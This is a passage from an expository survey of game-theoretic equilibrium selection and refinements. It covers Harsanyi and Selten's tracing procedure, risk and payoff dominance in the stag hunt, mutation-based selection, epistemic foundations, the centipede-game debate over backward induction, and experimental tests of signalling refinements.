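According to van Damme, their theory rests on three postulates. It must recommend exactly one strategy to each player, no player can gain by ignoring the recommendation, and the recommendation must depend only on the mathematical structure of the game, not on how the players came to be in it.

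The third postulate conflicts with forward induction. In the outside-option game, Player 1 can take 2 or go in and play a coordination game whose pure equilibria give (4, 1) and (1, 4). The coordination game is symmetric, so Harsanyi and Selten's solution must treat the players alike. This leaves only the mixed equilibrium, in which each player expects 0.8. Player 1 therefore stays out, and if he goes in, Player 2 must regard it as a mistake. Under forward induction, she instead expects his favourite equilibrium. But if she had held the outside option, forward induction would have selected hers. Supporters of forward induction must therefore let the solution of the coordination game vary with its setting, which Harsanyi and Selten could not do without giving up uniqueness. Van Damme considers both positions coherent and does not choose between them.

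### From a game to one equilibrium

The procedure breaks a game into smaller ones, solves those and assembles the results:

1. Give every move the same small probability of happening by mistake. The solution of the original game is the limit as this probability shrinks to zero.
2. Find any group of players whose incentives do not depend on outsiders, and solve their game separately.
3. Delete a strategy if another is a best reply to all the same beliefs and to some further ones. Merge duplicates.
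4. Find the smallest sets of strategies that contain every best reply to themselves. Each set supplies one candidate equilibrium.
5. Compare the candidates and discard those that others dominate. If several remain that nothing can separate, derive a new candidate from their average and compare again.

The last two steps use the tracing procedure, a method for turning vague expectations into an equilibrium, which Harsanyi (1974), in *The tracing procedure*, had circulated as a working paper. The stag hunt is a good game for showing how it works. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. Hillas and Kohlberg give these payoffs:

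| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 7 |
| **Hare** | 7, 0 | 8, 8 |

Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. The tracing procedure starts from a prior p, which gives probabilities for what each player will do. It then changes the game gradually. At stage t, which runs from 0 to 1, player i's payoff is

t uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) + (1 − t) uᵢ(sᵢ, p₋ᵢ).

At t = 0, players respond only to the prior. As t increases, they give more weight to what the others plan to do, and at t = 1 they play the original game. The procedure follows the equilibrium from t = 0 to t = 1.

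Suppose Player 1 initially thinks Player 2 will hunt stag with probability 0.9, while she thinks he will with probability 0.5. He expects 8.1 from Stag and 7.1 from Hare, so he plans Stag. She expects 4.5 from Stag and 7.5 from Hare, so she plans Hare. These plans are not an equilibrium, so one of them has to change. Given her plan, Stag is worth 8.1(1 − t) to Player 1 and Hare is worth 7.1(1 − t) + 8t. The two are equal at t = 1/9, where he switches to Hare. Player 2 would have switched to Stag at t = 0.6 if he had still been planning Stag. Instead, both players plan Hare from t = 1/9 on, and the path ends at the equilibrium with payoffs (8, 8).

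For some priors, both players want to switch at the same moment and the path forks. Harsanyi and Selten therefore added a second version, in which a small logarithmic penalty discourages players from giving any strategy a very low probability. In 1991 Stephen Schanuel and colleagues found and repaired gaps in the argument that this version always works. *A variant of Harsanyi's tracing procedures to select a perfect equilibrium* (2022) points out that the simpler version can also end at an equilibrium that is not perfect when there are three or more players.

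Harsanyi and Selten's complete theory gives one exact answer where other concepts allow many. Suppose two players receive a dollar if they propose the same division of it, and one of them can walk away with α dollars instead. The theory gives that player √α dollars or 50 cents, whichever is larger. A player with an outside option of 16 cents therefore still gets 50 cents, and one with an outside option of 64 cents gets 80 cents.

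The theory's answers are sometimes hard to interpret. Werner Güth and Selten applied the theory to the sale of an artwork that might be a forgery. At certain values the price jumped, and they admitted they had no plausible explanation. The theory also violates two of Kohlberg and Mertens's requirements. It can select weakly dominated strategies, and it violates invariance because duplicating a strategy doubles the probability of playing it by mistake in the first step.

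### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Harsanyi and Selten compare equilibria in two ways, one of which is payoff dominance. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player a higher payoff, so in the stag hunt payoff dominance selects the equilibrium with payoffs (9, 9).

Risk dominance selects the equilibrium that is safer for players who do not know which one to expect. If the other player hunts stag with probability q, Stag has an expected payoff of 9q and Hare has 7q + 8(1 − q), so Stag is better only if q is above 0.8. In games with two players and two strategies each, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the players' losses from deviating alone. Each player would lose 2 by deviating from (9, 9) and 8 by deviating from (8, 8). The products are 2 × 2 = 4 and 8 × 8 = 64, so (8, 8) risk-dominates (9, 9).

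The product may look arbitrary, but Harsanyi and Selten derived it from four axioms:

- Either one equilibrium risk-dominates the other or they tie.
- They tie if the game is symmetric and each player prefers a different one.
- The comparison depends only on the players' best replies.
- Raising a player's payoff in an equilibrium cannot count against it, and breaks a tie in its favour.

For larger games, they use the tracing procedure with a special prior. In the stag hunt, each player imagines that the other already knows the solution. He himself gives some probability z to the solution being (9, 9), and would hunt stag if z were above 0.8. The other player does not know his z and treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so she expects him to hunt stag with probability 0.2. Given that prior, the expected payoff is 1.8 from Stag and 7.8 from Hare. Both players start with Hare, never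 have a reason to change, and end at (8, 8).

Hans Carlsson and van Damme reached the same selection in 1993 without this prior, by assuming that players observe the payoffs with slight errors. In their example, hunting stag gives each player 4 if both do it and 0 to a player who does it alone, while hunting hare gives x + 1 against Stag and x against Hare. If x is below 0, Stag is better whatever the other player does, and if x is above 3, Hare is better. A player who observes a value just above 0 knows that the other may well have observed one below 0 and be certain to hunt stag, so he should hunt stag too. That makes Stag the right choice at slightly higher values, and the argument repeats upwards from there. The same reasoning extends Hare downwards from 3. The two ranges meet at 1.5, where a player who thinks the other equally likely to choose either action expects 2 from both. When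 x is between 1.5 and 3, both players hunt hare although they would each get more by hunting stag together. The argument uses only individual reasoning, but it depends on some doubt about the payoffs, however small, so it does not apply to players who know them exactly.

The two methods can disagree in larger groups. Suppose three hunters each get 1 from Stag if all three choose it and 0 from Stag otherwise, while Hare gives x whatever the others do. By Harsanyi and Selten's method, Stag is risk-dominant if (1 − x)² > x, or x is below about 0.38. Carlsson and van Damme's model selects Stag only if x is below 1/3. If x is 0.35, the first method therefore selects Stag and the second selects Hare. In larger games, risk dominance can also form a cycle, in which each of three equilibria is dominated by another.

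### Why payoff dominance came first

When the two criteria disagreed, Harsanyi and Selten followed payoff dominance and selected (9, 9). *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman, 2018) explains that they thought risk matters only while players are uncertain about each other. If one equilibrium is best for everybody, the players should all be able to see what to do. Harsanyi and Selten nevertheless regarded payoff dominance as an unsatisfactory, temporary solution.

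One difficulty is that payoff dominance can select a different equilibrium because of payments that give no player a reason to act differently. Suppose each hunter receives 2 extra whenever the other hunts hare. Neither can affect their own bonus, so hunting stag is still the better choice only if the other hunter does so with probability above 0.8. But hunting hare together now gives (10, 10), so payoff dominance selects Hare instead of Stag.

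Payoff dominance can also leave every player worse off when a smaller group applies it. In van Damme's example, Player 3 can end the game with 1 for everyone or let Players 1 and 2 play a coordination game. That game has one equilibrium worth (2, 2, 2) and another worth (3, 3, 0). All three players would prefer (2, 2, 2) to ending the game. But if Player 3 lets the other two play, payoff dominance selects (3, 3, 0), because they each get 3 instead of 2. Player 3 foresees this and ends the game, so everyone gets 1.

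### Aumann's objection and Harsanyi's reversal

One might still defend (9, 9) on the ground that players who could talk beforehand would agree to hunt stag. Robert Aumann challenged this in a paper published in 1990, using slightly different payoffs:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Here, a player who hunts hare gets 8 if the other hunts stag and 7 if not. Each player therefore wants the other to hunt stag and will promise to hunt stag whatever they actually intend, so the promises reveal nothing about their intentions. Hunting stag is worthwhile only if the other player will do so with probability above 7/8, and neither player has a reason to raise their estimate after talking.

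The objection is weaker with Hillas and Kohlberg's payoffs. There, a player who hunts hare gets 8 if the other player also hunts hare and 7 if the other hunts stag, so he has no reason to persuade the other to hunt stag. This makes a promise to hunt stag more believable in that game, even though payoff dominance and risk dominance each select the same equilibrium in both versions.

The objection is disputed even for Aumann's own payoffs. Charness (2000) tested it experimentally and reports in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* that Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin expected talk to work. A player who thinks the other will believe him does best to promise Stag and keep the promise. Farrell thought Aumann was right about players who choose their action before their message, but found the case less clear if the message comes first. Both views are consistent, because each depends on what players already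 believe about promises.

Harsanyi and Selten knew of Aumann's argument before he published it and discussed it in the postscript to their book. They concluded that players could not count on conversation to reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium. Anyone who considered payoff dominance essential to rationality would have to include it in the definition of rationality. Payoff dominance was therefore an extra assumption that no argument about individual players supported.

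Harsanyi (1995), in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, dropped payoff dominance and relied on risk dominance alone, which selects (8, 8) in the stag hunt. He credited the change to further thought about Aumann's arguments. His new theory measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, uses this to estimate a theoretical probability for every equilibrium, and selects the equilibrium with the highest probability. Comparing all the equilibria at once avoids the cycles that can arise from comparing them in pairs, but two equilibria can still tie for the highest probability.

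In the same year, Selten published a different measure of risk dominance for a restricted class of games. It agrees with the product of deviation losses in games with two players and two strategies each, but not always in larger games. Seven years after their joint book, Harsanyi and Selten were developing separate theories, and the recommended answer to the field's most famous example had changed.

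Gold and Colman defend (9, 9) in another way, through team reasoning. A player who reasons as a member of a team asks what the group should do and then does their part. If both players know that they reason like this, they hunt stag. This explains the choice only for people who already see themselves as a team. Gold and Colman doubt that anyone can show that rationality requires people to see themselves this way, and they look to morality for a reason instead.

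### Selection by rare mistakes

Other theorists tried to obtain a unique answer without assuming highly rational players. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, modelled a population whose members adjust to what currently succeeds, with occasional random mutations in their strategies. Peyton Young published a similar approach in the same year. In symmetric games with two strategies and two strict equilibria (ones where each player would lose by deviating alone), the population spends almost all its time at the risk-dominant equilibrium once mutations are rare enough.

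Suppose 100 hunters each play the stag hunt against all the others. In each period, every hunter chooses the best reply to what the others did in the previous period. Stag is the best reply only if at least 80 of the other 99 hunted stag. Without mutations, the population can stay at all Stag or all Hare forever, depending on where it starts.

Now suppose that in each period every hunter has an independent probability ε of doing the opposite of what the rule prescribes. If everyone is hunting stag, 20 simultaneous mistakes are enough to tip the population towards Hare, because the other 80 hunters each see only 79 others hunting stag and switch. If everyone is hunting hare, it takes 81 simultaneous mistakes to tip the population back. For small ε, the first shift has probability of order ε²⁰ and the second of order ε⁸¹. As ε shrinks, escapes from Hare become far rarer than escapes from Stag,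 and the share of time the population spends at Hare approaches 100%.

That share applies only over an extremely long run. With ε = 0.01, the 20 mistakes would coincide about once in 4 × 10¹⁹ periods. Over any realistic time, a population of this size that starts at all Stag will almost certainly still be there.

A more basic problem is the assumption that mistakes are equally likely whatever the population is playing. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, questioned this assumption using the usual interpretation of mutations as experiments. Players have little reason to experiment when everyone hunts stag, because they all receive the highest payoff in the game, but when everyone hunts hare, an experiment might help lead the population to something better.

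Suppose the mutation rate is εᵃ while fewer than 20 people hunt hare, and ε otherwise. The probability of leaving Stag is now of the order of ε²⁰ᵃ, while that of leaving Hare is still of the order of ε⁸¹. If a is greater than 4.05, the prediction reverses and the population spends almost all its time hunting stag. For very large populations the threshold is 4. The two rates have to shrink at different speeds for this to happen, because the exponents decide the outcome and multiplying a rate by a constant does not change them.

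Bergin and Lipman proved a general version of this result. By choosing suitable small mutation rates, a theorist can get arbitrarily close to any long-run prediction that the process allows without mutations. This holds for almost any account of how mutations affect play. In these models, then, rare mistakes select a particular equilibrium only because of what theorists assume about how mutation rates vary across states.

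The trembles in perfect and proper equilibrium have the same weakness as mutations. Both kinds of mistake become vanishingly rare, but their relative probabilities still determine which equilibrium is selected. Requiring an equilibrium to survive every pattern of mistakes does not help, because there may be no such equilibrium. In the stag hunt, each equilibrium fails under some mutation rates, and in some games no single equilibrium survives every tremble.

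A plausible story about mistakes does not settle which mutation rates to use either. Bergin and Lipman note that Myerson's reasoning, that people take more care to avoid mistakes that lose them more, could apply to mutations. In the stag hunt, a lone mistake loses 8 against each opponent when everyone hunts hare and 2 when everyone hunts stag, so Myerson's reasoning strengthens the case for Hare, while the argument about experiments favours Stag. Bergin and Lipman did not claim to know which argument was right, and called for models of why mutations happen.

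Even a good model of mutations would not answer Harsanyi and Selten's question. In the comments on *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash*, a LessWrong post, a reader asked whether such dynamics tell us about rationality itself or only about how limited agents behave. The reply conceded that a failure of limited agents to reach Nash equilibrium says little about what highly rational agents should do, and that theorists need to model highly rational agents directly. The same applies to equilibrium selection, since hunters who simply choose the best reply to last period's play have no theory of what the others will do next.

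## What does each refinement assume about players who see something unexpected?

Unlike those hunters, the players in the refinement literature do have a theory of what the others will do, but someone may make a move that the theory ruled out. Rationality, in the usual sense of maximising expected payoff given one's beliefs, does not determine what an observer should believe next. Neither does Bayes' rule, because it cannot update on an event that had probability zero. Every refinement therefore needs an extra assumption about surprises, and theorists chose different ones, which is the main reason there are so many refinements.

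### Five interpretations of one move

Recall the outside-option game, where Player 1 can take 2 or go in for a coordination game worth (4, 1) at Up with Left, (1, 4) at Down with Right, and nothing otherwise. Suppose Player 2 expects him to stay out and plans to play Right, but he goes in. Left is now better for her only if she thinks he will play Up with probability above 80%. Whether she should think so depends on why he went in:

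| Interpretation of the move | Where theorists use it | What Player 2 may now expect |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake | Subgame perfect, sequential, perfect and quasi-perfect equilibrium | Up or Down, since the mistake has no bearing on his next choice |
| A mistake, and probably a cheap one | Proper equilibrium | Down, because against Right it loses him 1 and Up loses him 2 |
| A deliberate signal | Forward induction, including the intuitive criterion and D1 | Up, because only Up could earn him more than 2 |
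| Evidence of irrationality | Criticisms of backward induction | Anything |
| A sign that she has the wrong model of the game | Work on uncertain payoffs | Whatever suits the payoffs she now thinks he has |

Strategic stability requires a set of equilibria to survive every pattern of mistakes, so it doesn't have to single out one pattern. In this game, it gives the same answer as the signal interpretation.

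If the refinements disagree because they make different assumptions about surprises, they should agree whenever the best reply to a surprise is the same under every interpretation. They do agree in the threat game. Once Player 1 has passed, Left gives Player 2 a payoff of 1 and Right gives her 0, whatever his reason for passing, and all the main refinements rule out her plan to play Right. The explanation also applies to games without a tree. In Kohlberg and Mertens's game where Top strictly dominates both other rows, Player 2's choice between Left and Right depends on which of those rows she thinks Player 1 is more likely to play by mistake.

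But the explanation does not cover the stag hunt, where hunters have no surprise to interpret and theorists still disagreed about whether rational hunters would choose stag or hare. Rationality does not determine what the hunters in that game expect each other to do.

### What rationality alone implies

Epistemic game theory studies what players must know or believe to play in a given way. In separate 1984 papers, Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce asked what players might do if their rationality were common knowledge. This means that everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

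A strategy is rationalizable if it survives repeated deletion. The first round deletes every strategy that is not a best reply to any belief about the other players. Each later round deletes every strategy that is not a best reply to any belief about the strategies that remain, until there is nothing left to delete. With two players, this is the same as repeatedly deleting strictly dominated strategies, including those dominated only by a mixed strategy.

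Every strategy in a Nash equilibrium is rationalizable, but rationalizable strategies often do not form an equilibrium. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* includes this game:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 4 | 2, 5 | 1, 3 |
| **Bottom** | 4, 8 | 1, 2 | 0, 9 |

Top with Centre is the only equilibrium in pure strategies, but all five strategies are rationalizable. Player 1 may play Bottom because he expects Left, which is Player 2's best choice if she thinks Top has a 70% probability. But she may play Right because she expects Bottom. Player 1 then gets 0, although both players reasoned correctly from their own expectations.

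Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, worked out what else players need to know to reach an equilibrium. They count a player as knowing something if he gives it probability 1. If every player is rational, knows his own payoffs and knows what the others have chosen, the choices form a Nash equilibrium, since each is a best reply to the rest. Usually, though, a player has only a conjecture, which is a probability distribution over the others' actions. Two theorems cover this case:

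- With two players, suppose that each knows both payoff functions, knows that both are rational, and knows both conjectures. Then the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.
- With three or more, suppose that the players have a common prior, meaning that their beliefs differ only because they have received different information. Suppose also that this prior gives positive probability to everyone's knowing all the payoff functions, everyone's knowing that all are rational, and the conjectures' being common knowledge. Then all the other players have the same conjecture about any given player, and these shared conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

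The proof for two players is short. Suppose Player 2 thinks Player 1 might choose some action. She knows his payoffs, his conjecture about her, and that he is rational, so that action must be a best reply to his conjecture. The same holds with the players swapped, and the two facts together are Nash's condition. The proof does not use common knowledge, although many theorists, including Aumann himself, had written as if equilibrium depended on it.

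One of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples shows why three players need a common prior. Rowena and Colin each choose heads or tails. She gets 1 if they match, and he gets 1 if they don't. Matt can take a certain 2 or bet that they will match, which gives him 3 if they do and 0 if they don't. In the only equilibrium, Rowena and Colin each choose heads half the time, independently, so the bet is worth 1.5 and Matt takes the 2. But if Matt thinks that each of them is equally likely to choose heads or tails and that they will match with probability 3/4, the bet is worth 2.25, so he takes it. All three can be rational and agree about how likely each person is to choose each action, and all this can be common knowledge, yet their conjectures are not an equilibrium.

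Matt's belief could be reasonable. Hillas and Kohlberg point out that someone who is unsure how rational people generally behave can treat one person's choice as evidence about another's, even if the two choose independently.

Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because players can also reach an equilibrium by luck. The conditions also do not exclude the equilibria that refinements were meant to remove. Aumann and Brandenburger show that players' beliefs can be arranged to meet the conditions for any Nash equilibrium. In the threat game, for example, suppose Player 1 is certain that Player 2 would play Right, Player 2 is certain that Player 1 will take, and each knows the other's conjecture. Both are rational, since planning to play Right loses Player 2 nothing if Player 1 takes. To exclude this equilibrium, theorists have to add an assumption about what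 Player 2 would do if she turned out to be wrong.

An obvious candidate is caution, which requires players to give every strategy of the others positive probability. Player 2 would then reject Right. But Dekel and Gul point out in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* that caution contradicts certainty, because someone who considers every strategy possible cannot be certain that the others will avoid irrational ones. Theorists therefore cannot simply assume both that players are cautious and that everyone's rationality is common knowledge.

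### The dispute over backward induction

The centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981, became the standard test of what common knowledge of rationality implies. In a short version, Ann can stop, with payoffs of 2 for her and 1 for Bob, or continue. Bob can then stop, with payoffs (1, 4), or continue. If he continues, Ann chooses between stopping (4, 3) and continuing (3, 6). By backward induction, Ann would stop at the end because 4 is more than 3. Bob would therefore stop at his turn to get 4 instead of 3, so Ann stops at once to get 2 instead of 1.

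Now suppose Ann continues. Bob was certain that she was rational, that she thought him rational, and so on, and he must give up part of this. Pacuit and Roy describe two possibilities. Ann may doubt that Bob is both rational and expecting her to stop at the end, or she may have made a mistake. If Bob thinks she will continue again with probability p, continuing gives him 3 + 3p on average, so he continues if p is above 1/3. But if Ann can expect him to do that, her first move was sensible, since it lets her stop later with 4 instead of 2.

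Dekel and Gul identify the flaw the critics saw in backward induction. The argument assumes that Bob would still be certain of Ann's rationality if he got a turn, yet it uses that certainty to prove that he never will.

In 1990 Kaushik Basu turned the criticism into an impossibility result. He wanted a theory in which rational players maximise at every turn and trust each other's rationality until someone makes a move that no rational plan could include, after which they cannot rule anything out. The theory must also permit any plan that might earn a player at least as much as the recommended one. No theory can meet all these requirements in Ann and Bob's game. If the theory tells Ann to stop at once and she continues, Bob must consider her irrational, so he may continue too, which might earn her 4. The theory must therefore permit her to continue. But then Bob has no reason to consider her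 irrational. He expects her to stop at the end, so he stops first and she gets only 1, which makes continuing irrational. In a related result, Philip Reny proved that, except in a rare class of games, players cannot all remain certain of one another's rationality, and of one another's certainty, at every relevant point in the tree.

Aumann defended backward induction in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) by proving that play follows it if players see all earlier moves and their rationality is common knowledge. Capretta later proved the same theorem in *Common Knowledge as a Coinductive Modality* using Coq, a program that checks proofs, so the dispute must be about the theorem's assumptions.

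Aumann assumed what he called substantive rationality, meaning that each player would choose rationally at every one of their turns, including those they know will never come. Bob therefore knows that Ann would stop at the end, whatever she did first. Dekel and Gul note that players in Aumann's theorem ignore the past when they predict the future, as do players in derivations by Giacomo Bonanno and Dov Samet. This resembles Selten's assumption that a deviation is a lapse that doesn't affect later choices.

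In *Belief revision in games* (1998), the philosopher Robert Stalnaker rejected that assumption, arguing that whether a choice is rational depends partly on how the player would revise their beliefs after a surprise. Changing the payoffs makes his argument easier to see. Let both players get 2 if Ann stops at once, 1 if Bob stops, 0 if Ann stops at the end, and 3 if nobody stops. By backward induction, nobody stops. But suppose Bob is certain that Ann will stop at once, and would take anything else as a sign that she was irrational and likely to stop at the end. He would then stop at his turn to get 1 rather than risk 0. If Ann knows this, she is right to stop at once and get 2.

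Stalnaker would call Bob rational, because his plan is best given the beliefs he would have at his turn. Aumann would not, because Bob knows that Ann's actual plan is to continue at the end, which would give him 3. In *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, Halpern attributes the disagreement to two meanings of "if". Both theorists ask whether a player would be rational if play reached a given point. Aumann keeps everyone's strategies fixed, while Stalnaker considers the nearest situation in which play reaches that point, where the player's beliefs can be different. Using a model that can represent both meanings, Halpern shows that both theorists' results are correct.

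In the original centipede game, backward induction requires less. Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, assumes only common knowledge at the start that all choices actually made will be rational. If play reached Ann's second turn, she would stop and leave Bob with 3, so he should already have stopped and taken 4. Play therefore cannot get past Bob's turn. Since Ann would get only 1 if Bob stopped, she stops at once. This argument does not involve what players would conclude from an irrational move.

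However, it requires knowledge that cannot be mistaken, and Aumann warns that belief with probability 1 is not enough. Elchanan Ben-Porath studied the weaker case, in which players begin with common certainty of rationality but can turn out to be wrong. The game can then end at any of its three stopping points. Suppose Bob is certain that Ann will stop at once, but plans to continue if she doesn't, hoping to get 6. If Ann believes there is more than a 1/3 chance that this is his plan, she should continue too, and if he does continue, she can then stop and get 4. Both players are rational throughout, and at the start each is certain that the other is.

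Halpern recalls that leading game theorists and philosophers spent two and a half hours discussing the dispute at a 1998 conference. Binmore, who had raised the objection in 1987, believed that most theorists had come to accept part of it: that rational players might not follow backward induction after a deviation. He still disagreed with Aumann about whether common knowledge of rationality would prevent the deviation. In *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012), he concluded that Aumann's claim could be justified if "knowledge" had a suitably different meaning. *On the Epistemic Foundation for Backward Induction* (Asheim, 1999) derives backward induction from common belief that players' preferences are consistent, instead of common belief that their choices are rational.

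### What if players are slightly unsure of the payoffs?

A surprised player may also conclude that she misunderstood the game. In 1988 Drew Fudenberg, David Kreps and David Levine asked whether refinements would still exclude the same equilibria if players had small doubts about the payoffs. A theorist modeling a real situation can hardly be sure the payoffs are exactly right. If an equilibrium is unreasonable in the model but reasonable in almost identical games, the case for discarding it is weak.

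A small doubt can make a large difference in the three-move game that illustrated subgame perfection. Player 1 either stops, for payoffs of (2, 5), or continues. If Player 1 continues, Player 2 either stops, for (0, 0), or continues, in which case Player 1 chooses between (4, 1) and (−1, −1). Subgame perfection excludes the equilibrium in which Player 1 stops at once because Player 2 plans to stop.

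Now suppose there is one chance in a thousand that Player 1 is an unusual type. This type gets 0 from stopping at once, 1 if Player 2 stops, and 5 from the outcome that gives Player 2 −1, so he always continues. If the ordinary type stops at once, Player 2 knows that anyone who continues is the unusual type. She expects −1 if she continues and 0 if she stops, so she stops. The ordinary type would therefore get 0 by continuing, so he prefers to stop and get 2. The equilibrium is now reasonable even by the standards of subgame perfection, because play sometimes reaches Player 2 and she responds correctly. The same reasoning works if the chance of the unusual type is one in a million.

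Even the threat game's bad equilibrium can survive if players might be wrong about their own payoffs. Suppose that in rare cases Right is better for Player 2 than Left, that only Player 1 can recognize these cases, and that Player 1 passes only in them. If Player 1 passes, Player 2 can infer that she should play Right. Hillas and Kohlberg conclude that allowing such doubts leaves few restrictions beyond those of Nash equilibrium.

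Many refinements assume that players remain fully confident about the payoffs even after seeing events they considered impossible. These refinements may still be right for some applications, but anyone who uses one to discard an equilibrium has to defend that assumption as well as the players' rationality.

Eddie Dekel and Fudenberg investigated in 1990 which strategies can still be ruled out when players are sure of their own payoffs but may have small doubts about other people's. They repeatedly deleted weakly dominated strategies in every slightly uncertain version of a game. The strategies that survived in at least one version were exactly those left in the original game after one round of deleting weakly dominated strategies, followed by repeated deletion of strictly dominated ones. Hillas and Kohlberg prefer this same procedure in the money-burning game. Theorists who exclude more strategies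 than this procedure does, without assuming an equilibrium, risk ruling out behaviour that would be reasonable in an almost identical game.

In the threat game, the procedure still gives a definite answer. The first round removes Right, after which Pass strictly dominates Take. In the example with the unusual type, the first round removes only the plan in which Player 1 continues and then chooses (−1, −1). Continuing is now at least as good for Player 2 as stopping, but the two moves are equally good if Player 1 stops at once, so neither strictly dominates the other. The procedure therefore ends with both outcomes still possible.

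Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris asked the opposite question, whether an equilibrium that theorists accept would remain a prediction in every nearby game. Dekel and Gul report that in games with two players, two strategies each and two strict equilibria, only the risk-dominant equilibrium can pass this test. In the stag hunt, that is the equilibrium where both players hunt hare. Some larger games have a single strict equilibrium, and it fails the test. Small doubts about payoffs can therefore lead theorists to accept more equilibria or fewer, depending on whether an outcome must be reasonable in some nearby game or in all of them.

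### Did epistemic game theory converge?

Theorists have derived Dekel and Fudenberg's procedure from several sets of assumptions. Ben-Porath obtained it for almost all games in which players see every earlier move, by assuming common certainty of rationality at the start. In 1994 Tilman Börgers obtained it by assuming that rationality, caution and the payoffs are almost common knowledge. That is, everyone believes in them with probability close to 1, believes with probability close to 1 that the others do, and so on. Because this leaves some probability for every strategy, it avoids the contradiction between caution and certainty.

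This agreement arises partly because, as Dekel and Gul note, a player who acts irrationally looks just like one with different payoffs. Assumptions about irrationality and about wrong payoffs therefore lead to the same strategies.

The procedure is weak, however, and theorists who wanted sharper predictions had to assume more about how players interpret surprises. In 2002 Pierpaolo Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi based forward induction on what they called strong belief. A player strongly believes that the others are rational if she remains certain of it as long as some rational plan could explain what she has seen. Suppose all players are rational, strongly believe that the others are rational, strongly believe that the others are rational and have this strong belief, and so on. Battigalli and Siniscalchi proved that these players will use the strategies that survive a form of rationalizability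 Pearce had defined for game trees.

In the centipede game, strong belief leads to the backward induction outcome for a different reason. If Ann continues, Bob looks for a rational explanation and concludes that she hopes he will continue so that she can stop with 4. He would therefore stop and take 4 himself. Ann foresees this, so she stops at once. Strong belief also leads to the backward induction outcome in almost all games in which players see every earlier move, although players may still plan different moves off the equilibrium path. In such games, backward and forward induction therefore seem to conflict less than the rival definitions suggested.

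Strong belief, unlike Dekel and Fudenberg's procedure, selects Player 1's favourite equilibrium in the money-burning game. It also answers the objection that burning money would discredit the reasoning that predicts he will not burn any. If he does burn money, Player 2 keeps as many levels of her belief in his rationality as still fit what she has seen, and these are enough to make her expect Up. Theorists in the 1980s had already disagreed about whether a player should try so hard to find a rational explanation.

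Bicchieri and Schulte (1996), in *Common Reasoning About Admissibility*, tried to derive both backward and forward induction from admissibility. In their model, players reason together about which strategies are weakly dominated and delete all of them at once in each round, so the order of deletion does not affect the result. Bicchieri and Schulte proved that the result is also the same for the game tree and its normal form. The procedure gives the backward induction solution in almost all games in which players see every earlier move, and typical forward induction solutions in others. In their view, the published examples in which the two principles conflict contain signals that a player could not credibly send.

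Their approach requires players to consider every strategy possible at the start and then exclude some, which raises the conflict between caution and certainty. In 2008 Adam Brandenburger, Amanda Friedenberg and Jerome Keisler tried to resolve that conflict by giving each player a ranked list of beliefs, each infinitely more important than the next. A player can then assume that the others are rational by treating everything consistent with their rationality as infinitely more likely than everything else, without ruling anything out.

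Rationality alone justifies one round of deleting weakly dominated strategies, and each further level of assuming rationality justifies another, for any finite number of levels. But Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler proved that the levels cannot all hold at once if the model contains every possible belief and beliefs vary continuously from one type of player to another. The only exceptions are games in which players are indifferent between all outcomes. Under those conditions, cautious players cannot all carry the reasoning through every level. The procedure still gives an answer, because a finite game needs only finitely many rounds of deletion. Models that leave out some beliefs do allow players who reason through every level, but different models support different sets of strategies. Later theorists avoided the impossibility by dropping the continuity condition or by weakening what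 it means to assume that someone is rational.

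## Did experiments favour any refinement?

From the late 1980s, economists paid people to play the kinds of games that theorists argued about. Subjects often reached a Nash equilibrium, and with practice they usually avoided those that the simplest refinements reject. But no refinement predicted behaviour well in every game, and changing the payoffs could lead subjects to an equilibrium that theorists had dismissed.

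### Refinements in competition

In *An Experimental Analysis of Nash Refinements in Signaling Games* (1990; journal version 1994), Banks, Camerer and Porter tested the signalling refinements against each other. They ran 13 sessions of six people, mostly students, and paired them anonymously and at random in each round. A sender of one of two equally likely types chose among three messages, and a receiver who saw only the message chose among three actions. Each point was worth 25 cents, and people usually played a game for ten rounds.

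Six of the games had two equilibria, one of which passed a stricter test than the other. Universal divinity is the D2 test applied repeatedly. NWBR, short for "never a weak best response", excludes a type that never breaks even by deviating unless some other type strictly gains. The table gives the share of outcomes in rounds 6 to 10:

| Stricter test against weaker test | Passed the stricter test | Passed only the weaker test | Neither equilibrium |
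|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential against Nash | 73% | 22% | 5% |
| Intuitive against sequential | 68% | 3% | 29% |
| Divine against intuitive | 43% | 10% | 47% |
| Universally divine against divine | 37% | 32% | 31% |
| NWBR against universally divine | 20% | 43% | 37% |
| Stable against NWBR | 56% | 6% | 38% |

The simple refinements appear to do best in the results, and more practice strengthened that pattern. When one group played the game in the second row for 20 rounds, every outcome in the last ten was the intuitive equilibrium. Another group played the universal divinity game for 20 rounds and still preferred the less refined equilibrium, by 47% to 23%.

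However, an equilibrium that passes one test also passes all the weaker ones, so the more refined equilibrium in every row is also the strategically stable one. Stability predicted 73% of outcomes in one game and 20% in another. The payoffs explain part of the difference, because senders tended to choose the message of the equilibrium that was better for their own type. In the NWBR game, the more refined equilibrium gives 1 point to one type and 4 to the other, while the less refined one gives 3 to both. Among senders of the type that would get only 1 point, 62% chose the message of the less refined equilibrium.

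### How Brandts and Holt steered play

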